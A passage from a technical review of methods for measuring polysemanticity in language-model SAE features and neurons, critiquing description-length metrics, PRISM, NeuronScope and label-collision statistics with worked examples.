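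Counting alternatives gives the right answer for the first four descriptions, so it corrects the error that qualifiers cause. It gives the wrong answer for the last three, because two of them list several examples of one concept and the other covers two concepts with one term.

How common such errors are depends on the features and the explainer, but the units that Mu and Andreas inspected give a rough idea. Of the 128 units, 40 were polysemantic, 78 detected a broad concept and 10 detected a concept under extra conditions. If the formulas for the first two groups all listed alternatives and those for the third did not, a researcher who took any list of alternatives as a sign of polysemanticity would flag 118 units and be wrong about 78 of them, or 66%. Also checking whether the listed terms seemed related would leave errors only on units like the one for vertical rails and lower the error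 rate to about 41%, but this check requires reading the terms, not just counting them.

Better test sentences could correct some descriptions before anyone counts their components. Ma and colleagues test each description against sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For a component such as "tennis", these might be sentences about badminton or squash. If the feature stays inactive on them, "racket sports" would be too broad a description. If it activates on them, "tennis" is too narrow, and a description that lists tennis, badminton and squash separately should have one component instead of three. These tests can catch components that are too broad or that the explainer has invented. A missing component is harder to catch, because detecting it requires an activating passage that the description doesn't cover, and the test may include no passages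 with a rare meaning.

A component of the text also needn't correspond to a part of the feature. *Exploring decomposability of SAE features*, an online write-up, reports informal tests that used a prompting technique to probe possible parts of single features. Some features split as intuitively as the Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues decomposed, but many did not, and the features were often less decomposable than their descriptions implied. Even when a feature does split, having several parts doesn't mean it has several unrelated meanings. The parts of the Einstein feature all relate to Einstein, so their number is better evidence of how richly the model represents him than of polysemanticity.

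Structured descriptions help least when features are highly entangled. Boggust and colleagues say that their language doesn't solve polysemanticity. It can handle a simple mixture such as clothing and Ernest, but for heavily mixed features the explainer often produces an incoherent series of symbols and common words. The number of components in such a series happens to be high, as it should be for a heavily mixed feature, but whether it is 7 or 12 probably depends on which passages the explainer was given.

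### Description length in bits

In information theory, "description length" means the number of bits needed to transmit data using an agreed code, not the number of words in a label. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model of the data is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

Mencattini and colleagues, who build on a 2024 paper by Ayonrinde and colleagues, apply this way of thinking to SAEs. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a copy of the dictionary. To transmit an activation vector, the sender only has to say which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds up their directions. If *k* features out of *m* are active and each strength takes *B* bits, a simple code needs about

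bits per token = k × (B + log₂ m)

The term log₂ *m* is the number of bits needed to identify one feature among *m*. With 16,384 features, 60 of them active and 8 bits for each strength, the message has 60 × (8 + 14), or 1,320 bits. If a dictionary of 65,536 features can reconstruct the vector equally well with 50 active features, the message shrinks to 50 × (8 + 16), or 1,200 bits. If a dictionary of about a million features needs 49, the message grows to 49 × (8 + 20), or 1,372 bits, because each active feature takes four more bits to identify and there is only one fewer of them.

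MDL-SAE is a proposal to choose the dictionary with the shortest code among those that keep reconstruction error below a set limit. It is meant to correct the habit of treating sparsity alone as a sign of interpretability. Maximizing sparsity alone would favor a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation vector in the data. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the dictionary would memorize the data without explaining anything. On images of handwritten digits, the MDL criterion favored features for line segments over features for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

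None of these quantities depends on what an explainer writes. Replacing the label "plural nouns" with a fifty-word paragraph leaves the number of bits unchanged, and a dictionary's code length is the same with or without labels. A result about description length in bits therefore doesn't support a metric that counts words, even if both papers use the term "description length".

The relation between code length and polysemanticity can even be reversed. Suppose a corpus contains two concepts, French and legal text, where 90% of the French passages are legal and all the legal text is in French. Two dictionaries with two features each can represent these concepts exactly. The first has a feature for French and a feature for legal text. The second has a feature for French legal text, which points halfway between the two concepts, and a feature for French text that is not legal.

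Each active feature takes 22 bits to encode. The first dictionary therefore uses 44 bits for a passage of French legal text and 22 for any other French passage, for an average of 41.8. The second dictionary always uses 22 bits. Its code is just over half as long, but its polysemanticity by the geometric measure is 0.25, compared with 0 for the first. The joint feature could still be monosemantic by the behavioral definition, however.

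Mencattini and colleagues prove a more general version of this, under simplifying assumptions that include concepts being at right angles to one another. If the best SAE with a given number of active features mixes concepts, any monosemantic SAE that reconstructs at least as well needs more active features. In one of their simulations, a small SAE started with nearly monosemantic features, and training rotated them into mixtures because that lowered the reconstruction error. The assumptions are strong, and real dictionaries may behave differently, but a shorter code doesn't prove that the features are monosemantic.

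Zhang and Wang treat the number of active features and monosemanticity as separate requirements for the same reason. Every feature in a dictionary could stand for only one concept while thousands of them were active on a single input. They also measured a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. Sparser dictionaries had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design for GPT-2 SAEs. Zhang and Wang leave open whether stricter sparsity breaks features into finer concepts or mainly concentrates activation in a few features.

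Dominance also matters for word counts, because an average over a dictionary gives every feature equal weight. Even if word counts measured polysemanticity perfectly, a plain average would barely reflect the features that the model's representation relies on most. In the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In an average word count, ten features have a weight of 0.25% in a dictionary of 4,000 and less than 0.01% in one of 128,000. Zhang and Wang also found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest.

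## Similarity among several descriptions of one feature

A word count or concept count uses a single description, so it misses any meaning the explainer left out. The polysemanticity score in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, instead compares five descriptions of each feature, each written from a different group of passages. It is the most developed and most checked text metric so far.

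### From a thousand excerpts to one number

The researchers run 512-token excerpts from the web corpus C4 through the model and record a feature's mean activation on each one. They divide the range between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these means into 1,000 equal steps and take one excerpt from each. This gives a wider spread than taking the 1,000 strongest excerpts would.

An embedding model, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its content. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into five clusters. It places five centers, assigns each excerpt to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its excerpts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The number of clusters, *k*, is fixed in advance, so k-means returns five clusters regardless of how many meanings the feature has.

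The explainer (Gemini 1.5 Pro) gets the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation in each cluster. Square brackets mark the tokens whose activations are positive and in the top tenth for that excerpt, which can be 51 tokens per excerpt, or about 1,000 per cluster. The explainer's instructions are to give the common pattern and not simply list the bracketed words.

The same embedding model then turns the five labels into vectors, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

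S = (1/10) Σ cos(e(sᵢ), e(sⱼ)), summed over the ten pairs with i < j

Here *sᵢ* is a label and *e(sᵢ)* is its vector. Despite its name, the polysemanticity score is high for features that look monosemantic. A GPT-2 XL neuron that Kopf and colleagues present as polysemantic scored 0.38.

### Results by model and layer

Kopf and colleagues applied the method to about 60 features in each of four models, 20 each from an early, a middle and a late layer. To test whether the labels were accurate, they had a language model write ten texts for each label, then compared the feature's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They summarized the comparison with the AUC, which is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. Useless labels should therefore average about 0.5.

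| Features | AUC, best of five labels | AUC, average label | Features whose best label raised mean activation | Similarity among a feature's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 92% | Clearly above that of random labels |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 82% | Low, often close to that of random labels |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 29% | Clearly above that of random labels |
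| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 38% | Highest of the four at every layer |

The similarity scores don't rise or fall consistently with depth, but with 20 features per layer, only a large trend would be visible. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, two layers' averages have to differ by about 0.09 to be distinguishable from chance.

A feature's five labels can resemble one another even when all five are wrong. The paper takes the high similarity among the Gemma labels as a sign that these features are the most monosemantic, but these labels are also the least accurate. Texts written for an average Gemma label activated the feature less than random texts did, and for 62% of the features even the best label didn't raise the mean activation. The single labels on Neuronpedia reached an AUC of 0.62 for the Gemma features, so the low figures are at least partly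 due to PRISM's labels.

One possible cause is that the top 1% of excerpts is a poor sample for a rare feature. Many features in the Gemma dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues examined activated at most 200 times in ten million tokens. Ten million tokens make about 19,500 excerpts of 512 tokens, so such a feature is active in at most about 1% of excerpts. If it is active in 0.5%, half of the top 1% that PRISM sorts into clusters don't activate it.

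### Testing the labels and testing the score

Kopf and colleagues ran two randomization checks on the labels. In the first, they replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random ones, shuffled the highlighting, and had the explainer label the resulting clusters. On GPT-2 XL, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the best label and from 0.65 to 0.54 for the average label. In the second, they reassigned the real labels at random, and the AUC fell to 0.65 for the best label and 0.52 for the average label.

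The best-label figures stay well above 0.5 because the highest of five noisy scores is usually above average, so the right baseline for 0.85 is about 0.65. This also affects comparisons with methods that write only one description. OpenAI's 2023 method scored 0.64 on the same neurons, well below the score of PRISM's best label but about equal to the average score of its labels.

The AUC depends heavily on which model writes the test texts. PRISM's best label scored 0.58 when Qwen3 32B wrote them instead of Gemini, 0.61 with Phi-4, and 0.71 with DeepSeek R1. The paper calls these scores slightly lower and notes that PRISM still beat OpenAI's method each time, but with Qwen3 the difference was only 0.04 and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Changing the model that writes the *labels* mattered much less, with scores of 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.79 for DeepSeek R1.

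All of these results concern the labels. In an appendix, the researchers also checked the similarity score by drawing five labels at random from other features for each feature and computing the same average similarity. In three of the four models, the real sets of labels were clearly more alike than the random ones. This shows that the embedding model doesn't simply rate all labels as about equally similar, but it doesn't explain why the labels of one feature are alike. They might share a meaning, or the feature might respond to several unrelated things that all occur in product listings, for example, so that every label mentions products.

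Llama was the exception, and its low similarity scores are hard to interpret. They could reflect extreme polysemanticity, since a feature with five unrelated meanings should have labels no more alike than random ones. Kopf and colleagues suggest that the labels of Llama's features are more diverse than those of other models. But labels that capture little about a feature would also look random, and this explanation is at least as plausible because the average AUC was 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5.

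### Five labels for two concepts

Suppose that two labels for the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two labels for different concepts have a similarity of 0.3. Consider a feature with two concepts, where four of the five clusters contain one concept and the fifth contains the other. Six of the ten pairs of labels are then within a concept and four are between concepts:

S = (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.66

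If the clusters divide three and two, only four pairs are within a concept:

S = (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.54

The scores differ although both features have exactly two concepts. The table gives the score for every possible division of five labels.

| Concepts | Labels for each concept | Pairs within a concept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 4 | 0.54 |
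| 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Under these assumptions, a feature with more concepts always gets a lower score, so the score could still rank features correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable once the similarities vary between features. If the similarity between the two concepts drops to 0.1, the feature whose labels split three and two scores 0.42, the same as one with three concepts. A feature with a single concept scores 0.66 if the explainer words its labels differently enough.

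How the clusters divide depends on how common each concept is and how much its excerpts vary. K-means places centers close to the excerpts, so a concept that appears in many settings tends to get more centers. A concept that accounts for 30 of the 1,000 excerpts may get no center of its own. Its excerpts then share a cluster with those of another concept, and the 20 excerpts given to the explainer may include none from the rarer concept.

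Kopf and colleagues defend the fixed number as a compromise that leaves room for several patterns without producing too many redundant or incoherent clusters. They also reply that if a feature has only one meaning, its five clusters will be much alike, so near-identical labels should give it a score that indicates monosemanticity. This does happen with one feature that responds to expressions of time, where almost all of Gemini's labels included units of time. But the reply doesn't help with the two features in the example, whose scores differ because a divided concept received near-identical labels.

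The researchers also varied *k*. With more clusters, the best label became more accurate but the average label became less accurate, because k-means divided coherent patterns. That experiment measured label quality, not the similarity score. By the same arithmetic as before, ten labels split between two concepts would score 0.69 if the split is eight and two, and 0.58 if it is six and four, so scores for different values of *k* aren't comparable. In the published version, the researchers concede that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the labels cover all of a feature's concepts, or even the most salient ones. For image models, *SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, determines the number of clusters separately for each neuron.

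### Topics and triggers

The reply about near-identical labels also depends on the explainer describing what activates the feature. Kopf and colleagues define a concept as a group of token-level inputs that produce similar activations, but their method clusters excerpts of hundreds of tokens, mostly by subject. If a feature responds only to the word "rate", its excerpts may be about mortgages, heart disease and crime, and the method will cluster them by those subjects. The labels will be alike only if the explainer picks out the word in each cluster and ignores the subject.

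One of the paper's own examples may show this problem. For a feature in a GPT-2 small SAE, the labels include "A person's name containing 'ib'" and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain the letters "ib". Kopf and colleagues present the example as evidence that their sampling finds several meaningful patterns. If the feature simply responds to "ib", it has one trigger, and the labels differ because the excerpts are about different subjects.

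The accuracy score can't reveal the problem. The label about IBM and cystic fibrosis has an AUC of 0.99, but texts written for it would naturally contain "IBM" and "fibrosis", which would activate a feature for "ib". A better test would use texts with the same letters in unrelated words, such as "Ibsen" or "fiber".

Another example is a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it describe quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. The paper takes this as hidden polysemanticity, but the neuron could still have a single trigger, since phrases such as "a year" and "an awful experience" contain indefinite articles.

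Clustering by subject can also hide polysemanticity. Suppose a feature activates on the word "however" and on closing parentheses. Both occur in text on every subject, so all five clusters would contain both, and an accurate explainer would label each cluster something like "the word 'however' or a closing parenthesis". The score would be close to 1, because it only compares labels with one another and doesn't measure variety within a label. One label for a Gemma feature, "Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes, and savings accounts", lists four subjects from one cluster.

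*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a method for image models, instead groups inputs by which units in the previous layer caused the activation. In a language model, this might put IBM and fibrosis together if the same earlier units respond to the letters they share.

### Wording and the embedding model

Labels can resemble one another because of how the explainer writes. The published labels include "Products or items and their specifications or descriptions", "Products or services with descriptions and/or characteristics" and "Locations, events, or entities and their associated details". Vague wording like this can make a feature with no clear meaning look monosemantic.

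Vague wording can also change the ranking of features if it affects some more than others. For the feature whose descriptions split three and two between two concepts, raising the similarity between those concepts from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.72, above the 0.66 of the other feature with two concepts.

The choice of embedding model matters too, because cosine similarities have no common scale. Van der Ben and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 among unrelated descriptions of an Apertus feature, which on the PRISM scale would suggest that the feature is fairly monosemantic. A threshold such as "below 0.5 is polysemantic" can't carry over from one embedding model to another, and even a ranking might change.

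In their experiments, Kopf and colleagues varied the number of clusters and the models that write the labels and test texts, but not the embedding model. Their method uses the embedding model twice, first to cluster the excerpts and then to compare the labels. If it places medicine and chemistry close together, excerpts on the two subjects are more likely to share a cluster, and if they do get separate labels, those labels will be scored as more similar. A researcher could check part of this without running the language model, by recomputing the scores for the existing labels with a different embedding model and comparing the rankings.

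### Weaker meanings

PRISM samples only the top 1% of excerpts, which may not include meanings on which a feature activates weakly. The invented feature for Los Angeles and Socrates activates on 0.01% of tokens. If no 512-token excerpt has more than one mention, the feature is active in about 5% of excerpts, and nine in ten of those mention Los Angeles. If the feature again activates much more strongly on Los Angeles than on Socrates, the top 1% of excerpts all mention Los Angeles.

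K-means will sort these excerpts into clusters such as film, basketball and traffic. If the explainer writes "Los Angeles" for each cluster, the feature wrongly appears monosemantic. If it instead describes each cluster by its topic, the feature correctly appears polysemantic, but for the wrong reason.

There are still good reasons to sample the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly. When Kopf and colleagues took excerpts from the lowest quarter of the activation range on GPT-2 XL, the best label had an AUC of 0.69, hardly better than the 0.68 for random excerpts. For the highest quarter, it was 0.85. In the three layers they examined, the mean activation of the 99th-percentile excerpt was always at least 5% of the maximum, and in two of the layers always at least 15%, so the sample doesn't consist mainly of negligible activations. These are sound reasons for a researcher who wants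 accurate labels, but they don't support a claim that a feature is monosemantic.

### Counting modes with NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* counts a neuron's meanings, which it calls modes, by clustering descriptions of the neuron. GPT-4o first writes raw explanations from strongly activating text, keeping every plausible cue. It then splits these into separate conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when". An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and HDBSCAN groups them by density, without a preset number of clusters. Each cluster counts as one mode, represented by the sentence nearest its center. GPT-4o then rewrites that sentence in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions each time, and the method keeps whichever best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

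Splitting the explanations addresses one weakness of PRISM, because a label such as "the word 'however' or a closing parenthesis" becomes two conditions, which can end up in different clusters. The refinement also helps, raising the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer tested.

The researchers studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. The average number of modes was between 4.5 and 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B, and between 2.3 and 2.4 in Qwen3 4B. These numbers are the same with and without refinement, because clustering comes before refinement. According to the paper, this shows that refinement makes explanations more precise without changing the underlying meanings. The order of the steps also means that the count is never corrected using the activations, so two modes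 that predict the same activations still count as two.

The paper's examples suggest that this matters. One Llama neuron has three modes: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and names of any populated place. Rolla is a Missouri town with a university, so each mode is contained in the next. Another neuron's modes are familiar words with altered spelling, irregular combinations of letters, and unbroken runs of vowels or consonants, but "unusual spelling" arguably covers all three.

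A third neuron has six modes, all about computer code, and several overlap. One is the "#" that starts a comment in Python, and another is the beginning of a comment line. According to the first raw explanation, the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. The count of six may therefore include one meaning several times and omit another.

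Refinement could even make the modes less distinct. Suppose a neuron activates rarely, and does so equally often and equally strongly for each of *K* unrelated meanings. A perfect description of one meaning has a correlation of about 1/√K with all the neuron's activations, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five. A description that covers all *K* could reach 1. If the method scores every mode on the same held-out text, as the paper's appendix seems to describe, it rewards rewriting a specific mode as a broad one. The mode that covers every populated place may have arisen this way.

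A researcher would need to state a level of detail before using the number of modes as a measure of polysemanticity. At the level of "place names", for example, the Rolla neuron's three modes are one, and the researcher would have to merge them before counting. Zhang and Wang also require a stated level of detail for monosemanticity, and add that the evidence depends on the explainer, the evaluator and the data as well.

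Each remaining mode would also need activations of its own. A researcher could test the Rolla neuron on sentences about a village with no notable institution, and on sentences in which "Rolla" is a person's surname. If the neuron responds only to the village sentences, the mode for the token is redundant. If it responds to both, that is some evidence of two triggers.

The method would have to be able to return a count of one. By default, the standard HDBSCAN software never puts all the data into a single cluster. The paper gives the minimum cluster size as two but doesn't mention changing the single-cluster default. If the researchers didn't change it, averages of 2.2 to 2.5 are close to the lowest the method can give, and a monosemantic neuron could easily count as having two modes.

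A minimum cluster size of two is also a problem, because two similar sentences are enough to make a mode. There are more pairs that could form a mode when GPT-4o writes more raw explanations or splits them more finely. Repeating the whole procedure with new passages and different numbers of raw explanations would show how much of the gap between five modes in Llama and about two in Gemma comes from the neurons.

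## Counting distinct and repeated labels across a dictionary

PRISM and NeuronScope measure variety among several descriptions of one feature. A researcher can also give each feature a single label and count the distinct labels in the dictionary. This count reflects how well the labels tell features apart, which has little to do with polysemanticity. The labels could all differ even if every feature responded to two unrelated things ("Los Angeles or Socrates", "tennis or tax law"), and a dictionary of monosemantic features could repeat one label many times. McCann calls this repetition descriptive collision and describes it as the dual of polysemanticity, because many features share one explanation, whereas a polysemantic feature has many meanings.

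### Measuring repetition

The simplest statistic is the unique-label share, which is the number of distinct labels divided by the number of features. Label entropy also takes into account how evenly the features are spread over the labels. If *pₐ* is the share of features with label *a*, the entropy is

H(A) = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

McCann's own measure, descriptive resolution, is the number of bits of information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to. With *N* features, of which *nₐ* have label *a*, it is

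I(F;A) = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature among *N*. The sum is the average number of bits still needed after reading the label.

Suppose four features have the labels "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "tennis" and "tax law". The unique-label share is 3/4. Picking out one of four features takes 2 bits. Half the time the label is "plural nouns", which leaves two candidates and 1 missing bit. The other two labels each identify a single feature, so no bits are missing. The average is 0.5 missing bits, so the resolution is 1.5 bits, or 75% of the maximum. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, which is also 1.5 bits. The two formulas always agree when each feature has one label and all features count equally, because *pₐ* is then *nₐ/N*.

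Entropy can distinguish dictionaries that have the same unique-label share. If four features have two labels between them, the share is 1/2 whether each label covers two features or one label covers three and the other covers one. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 0.81 bits in the second.

### 722 labeled features

McCann analyzed handwritten labels for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The 722 features have 235 distinct labels, which is 33% of the number of features. Of the 722, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other feature, and the other 129 each have a unique label. If one feature per label counts as the original, 67% of the features are repeats.

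Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. A set of 100 equally common labels would provide about as much. The remaining 2.85 bits are the information needed to pick one feature out of roughly seven.

McCann also reports an average of 3.07 features per label, but this gives a label that occurs once the same weight as "plural nouns", which occurs 101 times. Averaged over features instead of labels, the number of features sharing a label is more than 20, based on the published counts for the 15 most common labels.

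Some of this repetition arises because the labels leave out details that the annotators noticed. The annotators added notes to 70 features, and the notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages. Of the 70 notes, 39 contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

The 722 features also come from many dictionaries, because each layer and component of a model has its own SAE. Of the 106 repeated labels, 60 occur in more than one layer, and "plural nouns" occurs in 18 layers. A plural-noun feature in an early layer and another in a late layer belong to different dictionaries, so their shared label does not show redundancy within either one. A researcher looking for one of them also usually knows the layer already. To draw conclusions about a dictionary, one would have to compute these statistics separately for each SAE.

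### A sample chosen for grammar

Marks and colleagues selected features that affect how a model chooses between verb forms, rather than sampling features at random. For example, they estimated how much each feature's activation contributes to the model's preference for "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and kept the features above a threshold. They did this for four types of sentence, and in each model the circuits for two of the types share over 85% of their features. They also labeled a separate set of 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, taken from classifiers trained to tell biographies of male professors from those of female nurses.

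The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, as we would expect from how the sample was selected. Together they cover 326 features, or 45% of the corpus. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used have about 1.9 million features, so even a small fraction related to plurals could fill such a sample.

Choosing features by their effect could make a label much more common in the sample than in the dictionary. Suppose that 100 features in a dictionary of 10,000 have the label "plural nouns" and all the others have unique labels. A random sample of 722 features would contain about seven with that label, or 1% of the sample. If the 722 were chosen for their effect on verb forms, they might include all 100, or 14% of the sample.

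Without the 15 most common labels, 267 of the remaining 396 features (67%) still share a label, so the repetition isn't confined to a few labels. But 67% isn't an estimate for a random sample either, because dropping the most repeated labels lowers the rate in any corpus, and the remaining labels probably include more grammar. McCann accepts that the exact figures are specific to this corpus and says resolution is lower in Gemma (62% of the maximum, against 81% in Pythia) largely because more Gemma features from the same conceptual region were annotated.

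The code released with *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the labels mainly to plot circuits, where a short caption is enough. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. In a separate exercise, they had machine learning researchers describe features, and the researchers often wrote about subjects, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". Different annotators could therefore have produced quite different sets of repeated labels from the same features.

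### Would machine-written labels repeat more?

McCann expects automated labels to collide at least as often as the human annotators' labels, because explainers work from fewer activations and a general label can score well on detection. McCann didn't measure this, and it seems at least as likely that automated labels repeat word for word less often than human ones.

On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labeled one Pythia-70M feature "references to plural forms of nouns". This means the same as "plural nouns", but a program that compares strings would count the two as different labels. Longer descriptions are even less likely to match, because an explainer would rarely repeat so many words exactly. *MetaSAEs* (2026), for example, includes a description that uses 16 words to describe the word "too" where it signals excess and the context involves regret, a limitation or a bad result.

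Automated labels can also be more specific than human ones. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), GPT-4o mini distinguished "Reference to Number 21" from numbers in general. This is a selected example, and other selected examples show the opposite. *SAGE* (2025) criticizes the Neuronpedia label "multithreading synchronization" for not defining the feature's limits, and replaces it with a description that covers locks in computer code and excludes everyday uses of "lock". *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles but had a Neuronpedia label about third-person singular verbs. That false label could match the correct label of a real verb feature.

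McCann's prediction is therefore plausible for labels with the same meaning but doubtful for identical strings. A good test would be to have several explainers label the same 722 features and a random sample of features from the same SAEs, then count both kinds of repeat.

### Is it the model or the explainer?

Researchers have used similar counts to evaluate different things. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched each unit of an image classifier with the visual concept it detected best, and counted the distinct concepts to measure how interpretable the network was. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) studied methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. It counted the distinct examples each method used and treated a low number as a fault of the method. A count of distinct labels depends on the features, the explainer,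 and which features the researcher sampled.

| Result | Possible cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few distinct labels | Redundant features | Compare the features' directions and how often they activate together |
| Few distinct labels | Coarse labels | Ask for details that separate features with the same label, and test them on activations |
| Few distinct labels | Narrow sample | Draw features at random |
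| Many distinct labels | Varied features | Check that the features activate on different text |
| Many distinct labels | Varied phrasing | Label the same features again and merge paraphrases |

Researchers can measure redundancy without labels. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts the features in a dictionary that point in nearly identical directions and averages the count over several similarity thresholds. Duplicated features also tend to activate together, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests co-activation as complementary evidence. If 50 features have the same label but point in different directions and activate on different text, the label is probably too coarse.

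An accurate label can also repeat because a dictionary splits one concept into several features. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, reports two detectors for the word "United". In *MetaSAEs*, an ordinary SAE has one feature for both "too hot" and "me too", while an SAE trained with the paper's method has a separate feature for each sense. An explainer that labels all three features "the word 'too'" would use that label once for the ordinary SAE and twice for the other. The repetition would lower the unique-label share of the SAE that separates the meanings.

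Varied phrasing has the opposite effect. For a feature that consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", Meng and colleagues compare the Neuronpedia label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", with their own, "forever". If two features responded to this word and each got a different one of these labels, the dictionary would look more varied than it is.

### Penalizing labels that don't distinguish features

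McCann proposes two corrections to accuracy scores but tests neither. One, collision-adjusted detection, divides a description's detection score by the number of features with the same label. For "plural nouns", which 101 features share, a score of 0.95 would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

This takes little compute, but it can score a useless description above a perfect one. A useless description with unique wording can get a detection score of 0.5 by chance and keep all of it, while a perfect description shared by three features falls to 0.33. Adding a meaningless serial number to each "plural nouns" label would restore the full 0.95. The penalty also grows as researchers label more features, even if no existing label changes.

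Discrimination scoring is more promising because it uses activations. For a feature *f*, it works like this:

1. Find the *k* features most similar to *f* by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each similar feature *g*, draw *m* pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates *f* but not *g*, and the other activates *g* but not *f*.
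3. Give a judge model the description of *f* and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that *f* activates.
4. Compute the share of pairs in which the text that activates *f* gets the higher probability.

Suppose that *f* responds to plural nouns in algebra and *g* to plural nouns in biology. With the description "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer "the roots of the equation" to "the cells of the embryo", so the score should be about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should be close to 1. (By McCann's formula a tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts exactly the same probability would score 0. Counting ties as half would fix this.)

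With 8 similar features and 4 pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The result depends on how the researcher chooses the similar features. If two features activate on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to test. If they differ on only a few texts, the differences may be noise that no description could predict. A low discrimination score can therefore come from a coarse label or a near-duplicate feature, and the researcher still has to compare the features directly to tell which. McCann acknowledges that some repetition may be benign, for example when a model represents one concept in several layers.

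### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

The unique-label share is much like the type-token ratio in linguistics, which is the number of distinct words in a text divided by its length. That ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring and new ones become rarer. The unique-label share also tends to fall as more features are sampled, even if the explainer and the dictionary stay the same. If an explainer uses 100 labels equally often, a random sample of 50 features will contain about 40 of them, for a share of 79%. A sample of 200 will contain about 87, or 43%, and a sample of 1,000 will contain practically all 100, or 10%.

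Dividing the resolution by its maximum doesn't remove this dependence. One hundred equally common labels provide 6.64 bits whether they cover 1,000 features or a million, but identifying a feature takes 9.97 bits in the first case and 19.93 in the second. The resolution therefore falls from 67% of the maximum to 33%, so the 70% for McCann's corpus can't be carried over to a full dictionary.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) shows that networks can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by their total number of distinct concepts or by the number per unit. ResNet had the most distinct concepts in total, while VGG had the most per unit. The paper prefers the total because it reflects how many concepts a network covers. This is reasonable for measuring coverage, but a larger network has more chances to match another concept on the list.

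Ecologists faced the same problem when they compared the number of species in samples of different sizes, and their remedy, rarefaction, also works for labels. The idea is to compare subsamples of equal size. In a random subsample of *s* features from a dictionary of *N*, the expected number of distinct labels is

D(s) = Σ [1 − C(N − nₐ, s) / C(N, s)]

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *N*. Each term is the probability that at least one feature with label *a* is in the subsample. For the four features labeled "plural nouns" (twice), "tennis" and "tax law", a subsample of two contains on average 5/6 + 1/2 + 1/2, or about 1.83, distinct labels.

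Comparing equal numbers of features from two dictionaries can reverse their ranking by share of distinct labels. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features has 800 distinct labels, and a dictionary of 10,000 has 5,000, each covering two features. The shares are 80% and 50%, so the small dictionary appears more varied. But a random 1,000 features from the large dictionary would have about 950 distinct labels, or 95%. Equal subsamples measure variety per feature, so a researcher interested in total coverage would still need the count of distinct labels in each full dictionary.

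The subsamples should come from the same layer and component, and their labels should be made with the same explainer, prompt and corpus. Both dictionaries should use the same minimum number of activations for labeling a feature, because a rare feature may not activate often enough to get a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features, so a comparison needs several SAEs of each size.

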